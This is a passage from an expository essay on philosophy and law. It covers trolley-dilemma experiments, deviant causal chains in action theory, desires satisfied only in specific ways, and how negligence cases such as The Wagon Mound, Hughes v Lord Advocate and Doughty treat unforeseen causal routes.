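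Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, varied the push and the intention separately. They called the push *personal force*, meaning roughly that the agent's own muscles drive the harm. According to The Psychologist, students judged the agent, Joe, less harshly if he accidentally knocked the victim off the bridge while trying to reach a switch, or if he killed the victim by diverting a trolley. The researchers concluded that "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur". Feltz and May's figures for this study are consistent with that, in that the difference between means and side effect was 0.58 with contact and −0.02 without it.

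Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). Personal force made people more critical in every group of cultures. Combining it with intention had a clear additional effect in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive. The evidence that dislike of pushing is universal is therefore stronger than the evidence that the combined effect found by Greene and colleagues is universal.

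### Judging what someone intended

People who condemn harm as a means might be applying a moral rule about means, or they might first judge that the agent intended the harm and then apply a simpler rule against intended harm. Comparing their moral verdicts with their answers about what the agent intended isn't enough to tell which, because disapproval itself changes how people describe intentions. Joshua Knobe found that people say a company boss intentionally harmed the environment when the harm was a side effect of making money, but don't say a boss intentionally helped it when the side effect was good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Readers who say that this person intended the workman's death, but that the bystander in Switch did not, are letting their disapproval decide what counts as intended.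 If everyone did this, the doctrine of double effect could not explain the disapproval.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, dealt with this by removing the moral stakes. In one story, a driver rushing five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff road with a cord hanging from the car. In the harmless version, the driver is going to the theatre and the cord knocks a rock off the road. Twenty people judged the moral stories and another twenty judged the harmless ones. The harmless stories included matched pairs in which an event was either a means or a side effect. The second group saw nothing wrong in any of the stories, but still thought that agents intended the means more than the side effects. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant "very much" intended, they gave means an average rating of 2.88 and side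 effects 4.03. Their ratings of how far the agent had *caused* the event did not differ.

In a second experiment, 500 people judged stories such as one about a burglar who knocks over a barrel while running from a policeman. In the means version, the barrel hits a bystander, and the policeman has to stop and help. In the side-effect version, the policeman has to dive out of the barrel's way, and it also hits a bystander. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, people rated the means version 5.75 and the side-effect version 5.44. The gap grew when the burglar tried to cause the harm and failed (5.34 against 4.67). When he caused it by accident, people rated the means version no worse than the side-effect version (2.37 against 2.76).

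Cushman and Young conclude that the distinction between means and side effect influences moral judgement through judgements of intention. The distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it works mostly through judgements of causation. Bodily contact affected neither kind of judgement in the harmless stories, so the extra disapproval of pushing needs another explanation, and they suggest emotion. The first experiment had few participants, recruited through Harvard. The agents in the second were plainly selfish, which may be why the differences it found were small. In both experiments, the harm happened as planned, failed to happen or was a pure accident. Neither tested plans that succeed by accident, where blame is harder to assign.

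If the effect depends on judged intention, it should be weaker where people give intentions less weight. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when intentions matter to moral judgement. In one study it covers, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies did, though in every group this varied with the kind of act.

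### What the judgements are evidence of

Some philosophers accept these judgements because they think that using people wrongs them. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that what matters is whether an agent deliberately involves someone in order to gain from their involvement, and harms them by it, even if the agent does not intend the harm itself. This fixes a weakness in the older doctrine, under which a bystander who pushes the man off the bridge could claim to need only his bulk on the track and to regret his death as a side effect. For Quinn, it is enough that the bystander meant to put him there. Pushing the man treats him as material for someone else's project, and people have a claim against others not to use them in this way. The workman in Switch is in the trolley's path, but his presence there doesn't help anyone.

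Nobody may use one person, even to stop five others from being used. This may seem odd if being used is so terrible. Kamm answers that the prohibition expresses a standing that everyone has, including the five. That standing is a matter of what others may do to a person, so if it were permissible to use one to save five, everyone's standing would be lower, however many people were actually used. This answer is one reason philosophers dispute whether a moral constraint can be rewritten as a goal.

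Quinn's account has trouble with permissible cases of using people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body as the means of saving his comrades. Shelly Kagan points out that if somebody else had shoved him onto it, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm. Quinn can reply that the soldier consents, but then consent explains the difference, rather than the means distinction. Loop is also a problem for Quinn, who thought that using people is sometimes permissible but takes a larger benefit to justify. The bystander in Loop seems to use the man on the track, and 72% of people approve. If saving five is enough benefit there, it should be enough on the bridge, where only 51% approve. Something besides use must separate the two cases, such as the right not to be thrown off a bridge.

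Joshua Greene argues that the difference between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect has no moral importance. On this view, people have an automatic alarm that reacts to acts resembling ordinary violence, in which someone actively and personally hurts another as a means. The best argument for this view is that most of the difference in people's judgments depends on physical contact. Few people would say, on reflection, that it is fine to drop a man onto a track through a trapdoor but wrong to push him. If the intuition against using people is largely a reaction to pushing, it is poor evidence for a moral principle.

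Feltz and May reply that part of the effect remains without contact, and that it also appears in cases without violence. In one study, people thought it worse to use someone's rare book to divert spilled bleach from five other books than to divert the bleach and ruin one book as a side effect. Feltz and May also suggest that contact may only help people notice that a death is a means, just as opening your eyes helps you see that an object is red but isn't a reason to think it is. The average may also combine two groups of people. If half drew the distinction strongly and half ignored it, the average effect would be close to the one found in studies without contact.

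In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) concedes that personal force and the means distinction together don't explain why people respond differently to Loop and to versions of Footbridge in which a switch drops the man from the bridge. In all of these cases, the man's body stops the trolley and nobody pushes him. Thomson's rule would distinguish them, because dropping a man off a bridge infringes his rights however it is done, while turning a trolley does not. This suggests that people respond to more features of the route than Greene's two, though it doesn't prove Thomson's rule correct.

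T. M. Scanlon makes a different objection, which would hold even if everyone cared about means and nobody cared about pushing. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argues that an agent's intentions bear on how well the agent has reasoned, but generally not on whether the act is permissible. Suppose a pilot asks a commander for permission to drop a bomb that will destroy a factory and kill the people beside it. The commander would consider how much the factory matters and how many people will die. It would be strange for the commander to say that permission depends on what the pilot intends. A pilot who wants the civilians dead is a worse person, but that doesn't make a justified raid impermissible.

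A proponent of double effect can argue that aims shape what people do next. A pilot who wants civilians to die will look for occupied houses if the targeted ones turn out to be empty, just as Aquinas's defender will use more violence than necessary if the aim is to kill. That is a good reason not to let such pilots fly, but it concerns later harm and doesn't apply to a single raid in which both pilots would do exactly the same thing. Ordinary judgement doesn't follow Scanlon consistently. Participants in Cushman and Young's first experiment rated whether acts were forbidden or permissible, and they judged harm used as a means more strictly than harm caused as a side effect. But Kupfer and colleagues also describe people who thought it right to kill one person to save others and still thought badly of someone who *wanted* to do it. People can evidently judge the act and the agent separately,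 even if they don't always do so.

The last explanation is that people reject sacrifice because rejecting it makes them look trustworthy. Experiments in Western countries have found that observers trust people less, and are less likely to choose them as partners, when those people endorse sacrificing one person to save five than when they refuse. Looking untrustworthy should do people more harm in societies where they can't easily replace their friends and associates. Awad and colleagues found that people in such societies were less willing to endorse sacrifice, even after allowing for differences in wealth, religiosity and individualism. Kupfer and colleagues offer a broader version of the idea, in which people pay attention to intentions partly because intentions help them predict who will be a reliable partner. On that account, the route matters as evidence about a person, as it did for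 the parents who dismissed the drunk babysitter.

Awad and colleagues' result comes mostly from the countries in Asia, and they acknowledge that the theory could have predicted the opposite, since people who can choose their friends freely must also compete to be chosen. The signalling theory also assumes an audience that already dislikes sacrifice, and the audience may dislike it partly because of the thought of being used. The correlation between approval and how easily people can form new relationships is similar in the three cases (0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge). A concern for reputation might explain why some countries approve less of any sacrifice, but it doesn't explain the order of the cases or why all 42 countries approve least of pushing.

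## Intended results that come about in unintended ways

In a 1966 example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew is driving, intent on killing his uncle for an inheritance. The thought makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead and that wish caused the death, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed his uncle intentionally.

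Donald Davidson gave a simpler example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls, although he never chose to let go.

Both stories describe a *deviant causal chain*, a sequence in which an intention causes the intended result, but not in the intended way. Such chains are a problem for a theory of action that Davidson himself had made influential. People can have one reason for doing something but do it for another, as when someone who needs exercise walks to work only because the bus is late. Davidson proposed in 1963 that the reason people act on is the one that causes the action. This suggests that a person brings about a result R intentionally if the person intends R, the intention causes a bodily movement,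 and the movement causes R.

As Davidson describes him, the climber has only a wish and a belief. But the example works just as well if he has already decided to let go and the decision unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. All three conditions are then met, and he still drops the man by accident.

Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* uses the term *basic deviance* for cases like the climber's, where the causal chain deviates between the intention and the movement, so the climber performs no action. In *nonbasic deviance*, the chain deviates after the movement. Daniel Bennett imagined an unpractised gunman who shoots at a man and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired intentionally, so he did act, but he did not intentionally kill the man in this way.

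### Three attempts at a repair

An obvious remedy is to require that events match the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer argued in 1968 that to reach a goal intentionally, a person must also bring about the means intentionally. The nephew fails this condition because he did not mean to run over that pedestrian.

The condition is too strict if it requires events to match the plan exactly. Suppose a footballer shoots hard at the goal and the goalkeeper deflects the ball slightly, but it still goes in. The footballer didn't plan the deflection, yet surely scored intentionally. Hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it, so a workable condition has to ignore small departures and specify which ones count as small. Christoph Lumer suggests asking whether the agent would have acted in the same way after learning of the complication in advance. Keil adopts this test, and it gives the right answer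 for the footballer. It is less reliable for the gunman. If he cares only that his victim dies, he might happily have fired even after learning that the pigs would do the killing, and the test would then count the stampede as intentional.

John Searle distinguished an intention formed beforehand from an *intention in action*, which accompanies the movement. In 1983 he required the content of the intention to remain causally effective throughout. This rules out the climber's case, because his nerves took over from his intention. The condition is harder to apply to a fired bullet. A marksman who aims well and hits the target does so intentionally, but after pulling the trigger he can do nothing more to make the bullet arrive. Searle's condition therefore rules out ordinary shootings as intentional if it covers the bullet's flight, but doesn't rule out the case of the wild pigs if it covers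 only the movement of the marksman's finger.

Alfred Mele proposes that people must guide their movements while they make them. Suppose the climber decides to let go and his fingers start to open, but the feeling unnerves him and his grip gives way before he can finish the movement himself. Mele denies that this climber performs the action of dropping his partner, because he began guiding the movement but nervousness completed it. That seems right, and Mele hopes that physiologists could identify the difference in the body's motor control system. Keil objects that guiding a movement is already something an agent does, so a theory that tries to explain action by ordinary causes can't take guidance for granted. The physiology also wouldn't help with the wild pigs, because the gunman's brain and muscles could work perfectly and the chain of causes would still depart from his plan out in the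 field.

Davidson concluded that nobody could spell out what it takes for an intention to cause a result "in the right way". No intention, however detailed, can exclude every unwelcome way of fulfilling it. McDonnell is more optimistic, and argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that three well-known examples all break one general rule about causes, Stephen Yablo's requirement of proportionality. It says, roughly, that a cause should include enough detail to account for its effect, and no more.

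Keil sides with Davidson and explains the difficulty by comparing plans with novels. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so the question has no answer. A plan also leaves details open, but what actually happens settles them. The gunman's plan did not mention pigs, so strictly the stampede contradicts nothing in it. No law of nature makes the stampede abnormal either. The difference between normal and abnormal routes is like the difference between a medicine's main effect and its side effects, which is only that people want the main effect and not the others.

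Keil's own answer is that a deviant chain departs from the intention as the agent would specify it *afterwards*. Before firing, the gunman could only assume that things would go normally. Once he has seen the pigs, he can say that he did not mean to do it like that. Keil argues that this doesn't let people disown whatever they come to regret, because an honest answer has to agree with what the gunman would have said beforehand if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. An onlooker can't easily check whether it does. Suppose someone discovers years later that a fatal bullet bounced off a rock on its way. That person knows more about the bullet's path than the gunman did, but still has to know the gunman's attitudes to tell whether the bounce made the killing unintentional.

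### How far blame falls

Philosophers' verdicts on whether the acts in these cases were intentional don't settle how much ordinary people blame the agent. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003), in *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility*, tested this in four experiments. People gave less blame for bad acts, and less praise for good ones, when the intention, the cause and the outcome were all present but did not connect in the usual way.

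A later study gives some idea of how large the reduction is. Plaks and Robinson (2015), in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, gave 149 students in Toronto a story about Alex, who plans to tie Linda up and drown her in a lake. When Alex killed Linda as planned, students gave him an average of 5.69 on a scale from 0 to 6. When Linda died while trying to escape, they gave him 5.07. These scores combine answers about responsibility, blame, intention and how negatively to judge Alex, so they don't show how much blame alone fell.

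Nearly all of the fall came from students who read that the events happened in Canada, whose average rating dropped from 5.65 to 4.34. Among students who read the same story set in Russia, with the names Igor and Svetlana, the average barely changed, from 5.72 to 5.68. Plaks and Robinson think people consider distant events more abstractly, and so attend more to what someone was trying to achieve than to how it happened. Each version had only about 19 students, so the comparison needs repeating. If the difference is confirmed, the importance of the route depends partly on who is judging.

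In another of their experiments, 155 students read an adaptation of one of Pizarro and colleagues' stories, in which Barbara tries to poison her husband at a restaurant. In the deviant version, he dies from an allergy to a different dish. Again the students judged Barbara more harshly when the fatal act was under her control. This supports the original finding, though the researchers changed the story and also varied whether Barbara was thinking about the murder at the crucial moment.

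Luck seems to reduce credit more than blame. Plaks and Robinson told 466 Americans about Jane, who needs a goal to win a football championship. When Jane's shot went where she aimed it, people rated her credit at about 5 out of 6. When it veered off course and went in off a defender, the average fell by more than a point. This shot would have missed without the defender, unlike the one that the goalkeeper only grazed. The drop was more than a point both among people who tend to think of actions in terms of their purpose and among those who focus on physical detail. The comparison with Alex is loose, since the two experiments differed in many ways besides the moral stakes.

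*Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance* (Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney, 2015) compares blame and credit more directly, using increasingly strange causal routes. In its stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a treasured vase, and Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Each man fires wildly, but the vase breaks anyway. In the mildest version, the bullet bounces off a rock and into the vase. In the next, it bounces into the tyre of a passing car, which hits a post, which breaks a branch, which falls on the vase. Later versions add a rolling log, an old mousetrap, a frightened squirrel and a dog. In the last, a small boy chases the squirrel, loses sight of it and throws the vase in frustration.

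Each of the 306 participants read one version and rated how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether he broke the vase, and whether he broke it intentionally. All three ratings fell as the chain grew stranger, but blame fell least. In the first four versions, people were more willing to say that Sam broke the vase intentionally than that Fred did. Once the boy threw it, this difference was no longer statistically significant, and several people explained that the boy had broken the vase. Participants still gave Sam far more blame than they gave Fred credit.

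Sousa and colleagues explain this by saying that "intentionally" has two ordinary meanings. In the first, which they call naïve, a person brings about a result intentionally if they intended it and it happened. In the second, the result must also come about by the planned means. People thinking about blame tend to use the first, because deciding to do harm is what makes someone blameworthy. People thinking about credit are more divided, since many want to reward skill. One participant wrote of Sam that the "alternate circumstances are irrelevant", while another said that Fred never meant to break the vase with a ricochet.

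In the last version, the boy's throw replaces the dog's accidental bump. Sousa and colleagues think it plausible that another person's involvement matters more than the number of steps or the time they take, though each version had only about 30 readers. Courts have to weigh similar features when a careless act causes harm through a freak accident.

### When dislike colours the judgement

Mark Alicke and David Rose offer a less flattering explanation of why blame is so persistent. On their *culpable control model*, people who dislike an agent's motives look for reasons to blame the agent and exaggerate how much control the agent had. Sousa and colleagues think people select one of two legitimate meanings, but on this model the wish to blame distorts how people read the evidence. The two accounts lead to similar predictions about Sam and the vase, so that experiment does little to decide between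 them.

Alicke and Rose, in *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, call any sequence "deviant" if it departs from what the agent expected or wanted. This definition covers far more than the cases of the nephew and the climber, and they describe six types of deviant sequence.

- An attempt fails, as when a jealous husband shoots what he thinks is his rival and hits a pillow.
- The outcome was inevitable, whatever the agent did.
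- Another cause does most of the work. Someone slips a drug into a drink to put the victim in a coma, unaware that somebody else has already added a fatal dose.
- The agent causes a side effect that they foresaw but did not want.
- The consequences run on much further than the agent foresaw.
- Someone forces the agent to act, and the agent unexpectedly benefits. Ivan blackmails Boris into taking Ivan's sister to a school dance, and the two fall in love.

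The list separates questions that are easy to confuse. The failed attempt doesn't produce the intended result, and the side effect was never intended, so in neither case does the agent get what they wanted by an unintended route. The drugged drink shows that an agent's contribution to a result can shrink until it makes no difference, even though the agent still wants to cause harm.

Alicke and his colleagues tested the second type with a story about a man on his way to see his dying mother in hospital. He stops either to help the victims of a car accident or to sell drugs to a friend, and both stops take equally long. In some versions he would have arrived in time without the stop, and in others his mother dies just as he sets out. Alicke and Rose report that this made no difference to how people judged the man who helped, but people blamed the drug dealer more, and thought he had done more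 to cause the outcome, when he could have arrived in time. Since both men could have avoided the same delay, people seem to have let their opinion of the stop affect their judgement of what it caused. They may also have thought that helping the injured justified missing the visit, which would explain the difference in blame but not in judged causation.

### When the sentence comes true but the wish does not

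The nephew would have described his aim as his uncle's death, and his uncle did die. Whether the nephew got what he wanted depends on how desires relate to the sentences people use to report them. In *Specifying Desires* (2013), the philosopher Delia Graff Fara gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. That report of her desire is true, but catching a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal.

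Fara's example is meant to show that a true report of a desire can leave out part of what the person wants. By contrast, if Fiona believes that she has caught a fish, any fish makes her belief true, including a poisoned minnow. Many philosophers have assumed that desires follow the same pattern, so that if someone wants *p*, that person has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible situations where *p* is true.

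David Braun and Jesse Prinz answer that satisfying a desire differs from satisfying a person. On this view, the minnow satisfies Fiona's desire to catch a fish, though she may be far from pleased. The dispute then seems to depend on competing intuitions about when people get what they want.

Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want* (2020), try to settle the question by looking at what people are inclined to do. They rely on the principle that if a desire is satisfied in exactly the situations where *p* is true, then someone with that desire is disposed to do whatever they believe will bring about *p*. Suppose Millie is eating a biscuit and says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator has gone off. She knows that drinking it would make it true that she drinks milk, but she isn't at all inclined to do so. So she wants to drink milk, but she has no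 desire that just any milk would satisfy. They call such desires *ways-specific*, because only some ways of bringing about what someone says they want will satisfy them.

Millie's statement that she wants milk is true but incomplete. One could object that she spoke loosely and really wants only *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris and says at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if someone points out where the city ends. Millie doesn't have to take anything back when someone points out that she wants fresh milk, because it is true both that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk.

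Another reply is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her wish to avoid being sick holds her back. Competing desires can have this effect, as when Portia is drawn to buying a Porsche but doesn't because it would ruin her. To exclude this explanation, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, who wants someone to plant a tree in her garden by tonight to hide a neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get today are bonsais, which would hide nothing. A bonsai would do no harm, and she would not care if a friend offered to plant one. Trina makes no effort to get a bonsai, even though she has no competing desire that could be holding her back.

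Trina wants a tree only as a means of hiding the statue, but wanting something as a means is still a way of wanting it, so a defender of the old view can't dismiss the example on that ground. The missing detail comes from her purpose, since anyone who knew what the tree was for could work out that a bonsai won't do.

The distinction between satisfying people and satisfying their desires doesn't defeat the argument either. People work to be remembered after they die, although they know they won't be there to feel satisfied. They are therefore disposed to satisfy the desire itself, not just to produce a feeling. The argument's weakest point is the principle about behaviour. Someone who is sure that *p* alone satisfies Millie's desire can reject the principle and say that people are disposed to pursue only the attractive ways of satisfying their desires. But they would then have to give up a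 simple and widely held view of what it is to desire something.

Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open which ways of making a sentence true will satisfy the desire it reports. They object to Fara's earlier suggestion that a person wants *p* if they have a desire with a more specific content *q* that guarantees *p*. This fits Millie, because drinking fresh milk guarantees drinking milk. But dying quickly also guarantees dying, and people who want to die quickly when the time comes don't therefore want to die.

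These views have different implications for instructions that name only a result. Suppose Trina tells a gardener to plant a tree by tonight, and comes home to a bonsai. If Grant and Phillips-Brown are right, the gardener has done what she said but not what she wanted, even though she described her desire truthfully. Checking for a tree would catch a gardener who planted nothing, but it could not show that the job was done. On Braun's view, the gardener has satisfied Trina's desire for a tree, and her complaint must come from other desires she did not mention. Either way, her instruction left out information the gardener needed, just as the outcome pump's user left out necessary information by asking only for distance from the building.

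The bonsai, the minnow and the spoiled milk are all disappointing *results*, so they don't show that a desire can be specific about how a result comes about. Suppose two runners want to win a race, and each could do so by bribing the favourite to lose. The first sees nothing attractive in a bought victory, just as Millie sees nothing attractive in the spoiled milk, so only an honest win would satisfy that runner's desire. The second would enjoy any victory and holds back only because bribery is wrong, much as Portia holds back from the Porsche. Both might tell their coach to make sure they win. If the coach then bribes the favourite, the first runner hasn't got what they wanted, while the second has, but in a way they would have refused.

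## How negligence law treats an unexpected causal path

Philosophers can leave open how far events may stray from a plan before the result stops being the agent's doing, but judges have to decide because an injured person wants to know who will pay. Most of these cases concern *negligence*, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Careless people don't usually mean to hurt anyone, so judges compare what happened with what a sensible person would have expected to go wrong, rather than with a plan.

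### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, broke it, and so caused the harm. Lawyers in Britain and the United States split the question of cause into two stages. The court first considers *cause in fact*, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. It then decides whether the act was a *proximate cause*, connected to the harm closely enough, or in the right way, for the law to hold the defendant liable. British lawyers often call the second stage "remoteness".

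The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives an example based on an 1859 case. A railway company carelessly delays a train, and much later a flood hits it a long way down the track. To apply the but-for test, a judge imagines the world without the defendant's act and checks whether the harm still occurs. The delay passes this test because without it the train would have been somewhere else when the flood came. The route from the act to the harm makes no difference. By this standard, almost anything can be a cause. For example, Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada.

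The test also fails in the opposite direction, by excluding a real cause. Suppose a defendant's fire burns down a house just before a second fire arrives that would have destroyed it too. Either fire alone would have burned the house down, so neither passes the test, although the defendant's fire plainly did the damage. One repair is to describe the harm more precisely, as the destruction of this house at this time and in this manner. That works here, but it puts part of the causal route into the description of the result, and it is hard to know how much detail to include. If the description includes every detail of how the harm occurred, everything that affected any detail becomes a cause.

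Courts therefore do most of the sorting at the second stage, where the route matters a great deal. They have no single definition of proximate cause. Judges have written that the cause must be direct, that it must not be remote, that the harm must be foreseeable, and that the causal route must not be freakish. They often treat these phrases as synonyms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that decided cases show they are not.

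### What a reasonable person could foresee

*Polemis* (1921) was the leading English case on unforeseeable harm for forty years. Stevedores carelessly let a rope catch some boards, and one fell into a ship's hold. It struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Anyone could have expected a falling board to do some damage, but not to cause a spark. The Court of Appeal still made the ship's charterers pay for the whole loss, because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

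The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, rejected this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after a ship that spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Some of the oil congealed on a dock company's slipways and interfered with its work. The oil also caught fire and damaged the company's property. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under the rule in *Polemis*, the careless defendant would have been liable for the fire as well as for the dirty slipways. The Privy Council held instead that defendants are liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person should have foreseen, which ruled out liability for the fire.

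Viscount Simonds, who gave the judgment, found support in older cases such as *Sharp v Powell* (1872). The defendant's servant illegally washed a van in the street, and the water ran towards a drain about 25 yards away. Ice had blocked the drain in exceptionally cold weather, so the water spread over the road and froze, and a horse slipped on it and broke a leg. The defendant was not liable, because there was no evidence that he knew the drain was blocked.

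The rule in *The Wagon Mound* concerns the kind of damage, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a foreseeable kind of damage comes about by a route nobody could have foreseen. British courts faced that problem twice in 1963.

### Two burns and two answers

One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended while they took a tea break. A tent covered it, and four lighted paraffin lamps stood around it to warn traffic. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps down the hole to explore. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it back in. Paraffin escaped and vaporised, and the lamp's flame ignited the vapour. The explosion sent flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

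In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp exploded. Anyone could have foreseen that a child might break a lamp and burn himself, but the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts dismissed the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords reversed their decision. Lord Reid held that the lamp was a known source of danger and that its unpredictable behaviour was no defence. Lord Guest called the explosion "an immaterial event in the chain of causation", because it was only one of the ways in which a paraffin lamp can burn someone. Lord Jenkins pointed out how odd it would be if a boy could claim after tipping the lamp over his clothes and setting them alight, but not after the lamp exploded in his face.

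Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). The defendants hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide, kept at 800 degrees Centigrade under loose covers of asbestos cement. A workman knocked a cover into one of the baths. Nobody thought this dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including a man who had come to give the foreman a message. Later experiments showed that above 500 degrees the cover material breaks down and releases water, which turns to steam. Factories had used such covers for twenty years without anyone discovering this.

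The injured man's lawyer, relying on *Hughes*, argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath could splash hot liquid on people and burn them, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The judges disagreed, and the man lost the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him.

| | *Hughes* | *Doughty* |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that people could foresee | Spilled paraffin catches fire and burns a boy | A falling object splashes hot liquid on a worker |
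| Accident that happened | Paraffin vapour explodes and burns the boy | A chemical reaction throws hot liquid over a worker |
| Broad description | Burns from a paraffin lamp | Burns from liquid leaving the bath |
| Narrow description | Burns from a vapour explosion | Burns from a chemical eruption |
| Description the judges used | Broad | Narrow |
| Was the defendant liable? | Yes | No |

Both accidents were foreseeable under the broad descriptions but not the narrow ones, and a judge can't determine from the *Wagon Mound* rule which description to use. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, called the explosion in *Hughes* "a variant of the foreseeable" but thought it "quite unrealistic" to describe the eruption in *Doughty* as a variant of splashing.

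The judges in *Doughty* offered several ways to reconcile the decisions. Lord Justice Harman wrote that the damage was of an entirely different kind from what a splash would do, which is hard to accept because both would have been burns from the same liquid. Lord Pearce observed that the lamp was a known danger and the cover was not. He was right, but the molten cyanide was also a known danger, and it burned the man.

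Lord Justice Diplock's better answer was that the defendants had not been negligent towards this man at all. A splash would have travelled only about a foot, and he was out of its reach. Nobody knew at the time that the cover could cause an explosion, so even dropping it in on purpose would not have been careless about that risk. The Post Office workmen, by contrast, had carelessly exposed the boy to the lamp that burned him. On this reading, the cases differ in whether the injured person was in danger from the foreseeable accident, and the judges didn't need to decide how similar an eruption is to a splash.

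This reconciles the two results, but they still depend on how narrowly the duty is described. Diplock described the defendants' duty as a duty not to knock the cover into the bath *in such a way as to cause a splash* that would injure the man. On that wording, the man would lose even if he had been standing right beside the bath, because the cover slid in without a splash. But one could describe the workmen's duty in *Hughes* just as narrowly, as a duty not to let a boy spill burning paraffin on himself, and then the boy would lose too. It may help to consider what precaution the defendant should have taken. A watchman at the manhole would have prevented both a fire and an explosion. Lowering the cover gently into the bath would have prevented a splash but not the eruption, although fastening it in place would have prevented both.

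The route still matters under *Hughes*. Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which a man carrying a tea urn through a Glasgow tea room let it slip and scalded some children. He thought that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the owners would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children out of the way. The children would have had the same burns from the same tea, but the falling ceiling would have been the cause.

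### The risks that made the act careless

Many lawyers now state the rule in terms of risk. A defendant is liable only for harm that results from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. But an unloaded gun would have broken her toe too, and handing her one would not have been careless. The hunter is therefore not liable for the broken toe, even though it would not have happened without the hunter's carelessness.

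The rule considers one feature of the causal route, namely whether the harm came about through whatever made the act wrong. In *South Australia Asset Management Corp v York Montague* (1996), Lord Hoffmann illustrated this with a mountaineer who is worried about his knee. A doctor examines it carelessly and pronounces it fit, so the mountaineer goes on an expedition that he would otherwise have called off. The doctor has to pay if the bad knee gives way during a climb and he is injured, but not if he is injured by an avalanche, which is a foreseeable risk of mountaineering but has nothing to do with his knee. The difference is that the avalanche would have hit him even if the doctor's report had been true.

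The UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Meadows v Khan* (2021). A woman asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor negligently told her that she did not. She later had a son with severe haemophilia and severe autism, which was unrelated to the gene. Correct advice would have led to testing, and she would have ended the pregnancy, so she would have avoided the costs of both conditions. The haemophilia added about £1.4 million to the cost of raising him, and the autism added about £7.6 million. The trial judge awarded both sums. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court allowed only the cost of the haemophilia, because that was the risk she had consulted the doctor about.

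In *Keeping Negligence Simple*, Nolan and Plunkett argue that the Supreme Court made an easy case look hard. The majority set out six questions for judges and treated the autism as outside the "scope" of the doctor's duty. Nolan and Plunkett would instead ask, later in the analysis, whether the harm came from the risk that made the advice negligent. They warn that almost any question in negligence law can be recast as one about the scope of a duty. Diplock's reasoning in *Doughty* is an early example, since he settled a dispute about the causal route by the way he worded the duty.

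The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more basic objection, that the risk rule leaves out much of what courts care about. A man sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. Then lightning relights it, or a passing stranger does so for fun, and the guard dies. The death is the kind of harm that made the man's act wrong, so he is responsible for it under the risk rule, but under the usual legal doctrines he did not legally cause it.

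Courts are much less willing to excuse a defendant because of an unusual condition that existed before he acted than because of an unusual event that happened afterwards. If someone hits a man with an abnormally thin skull and the man dies, the attacker has legally caused the death, however rare the condition.

### When someone else steps in

Lawyers say that a later event such as the lightning or the stranger's act "breaks the chain" of causation, and call it a *superseding cause*. In 1959 the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré argued that two kinds of event, free and informed human acts and abnormal coincidences, have this effect in everyday thinking as well as in court. The human act must come after the defendant's and make a real difference to the harm. The person must also act voluntarily, usually with intent to harm or at least recklessly, and not because the defendant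 gave them a motive. An act by a child or by someone under threat doesn't break the chain.

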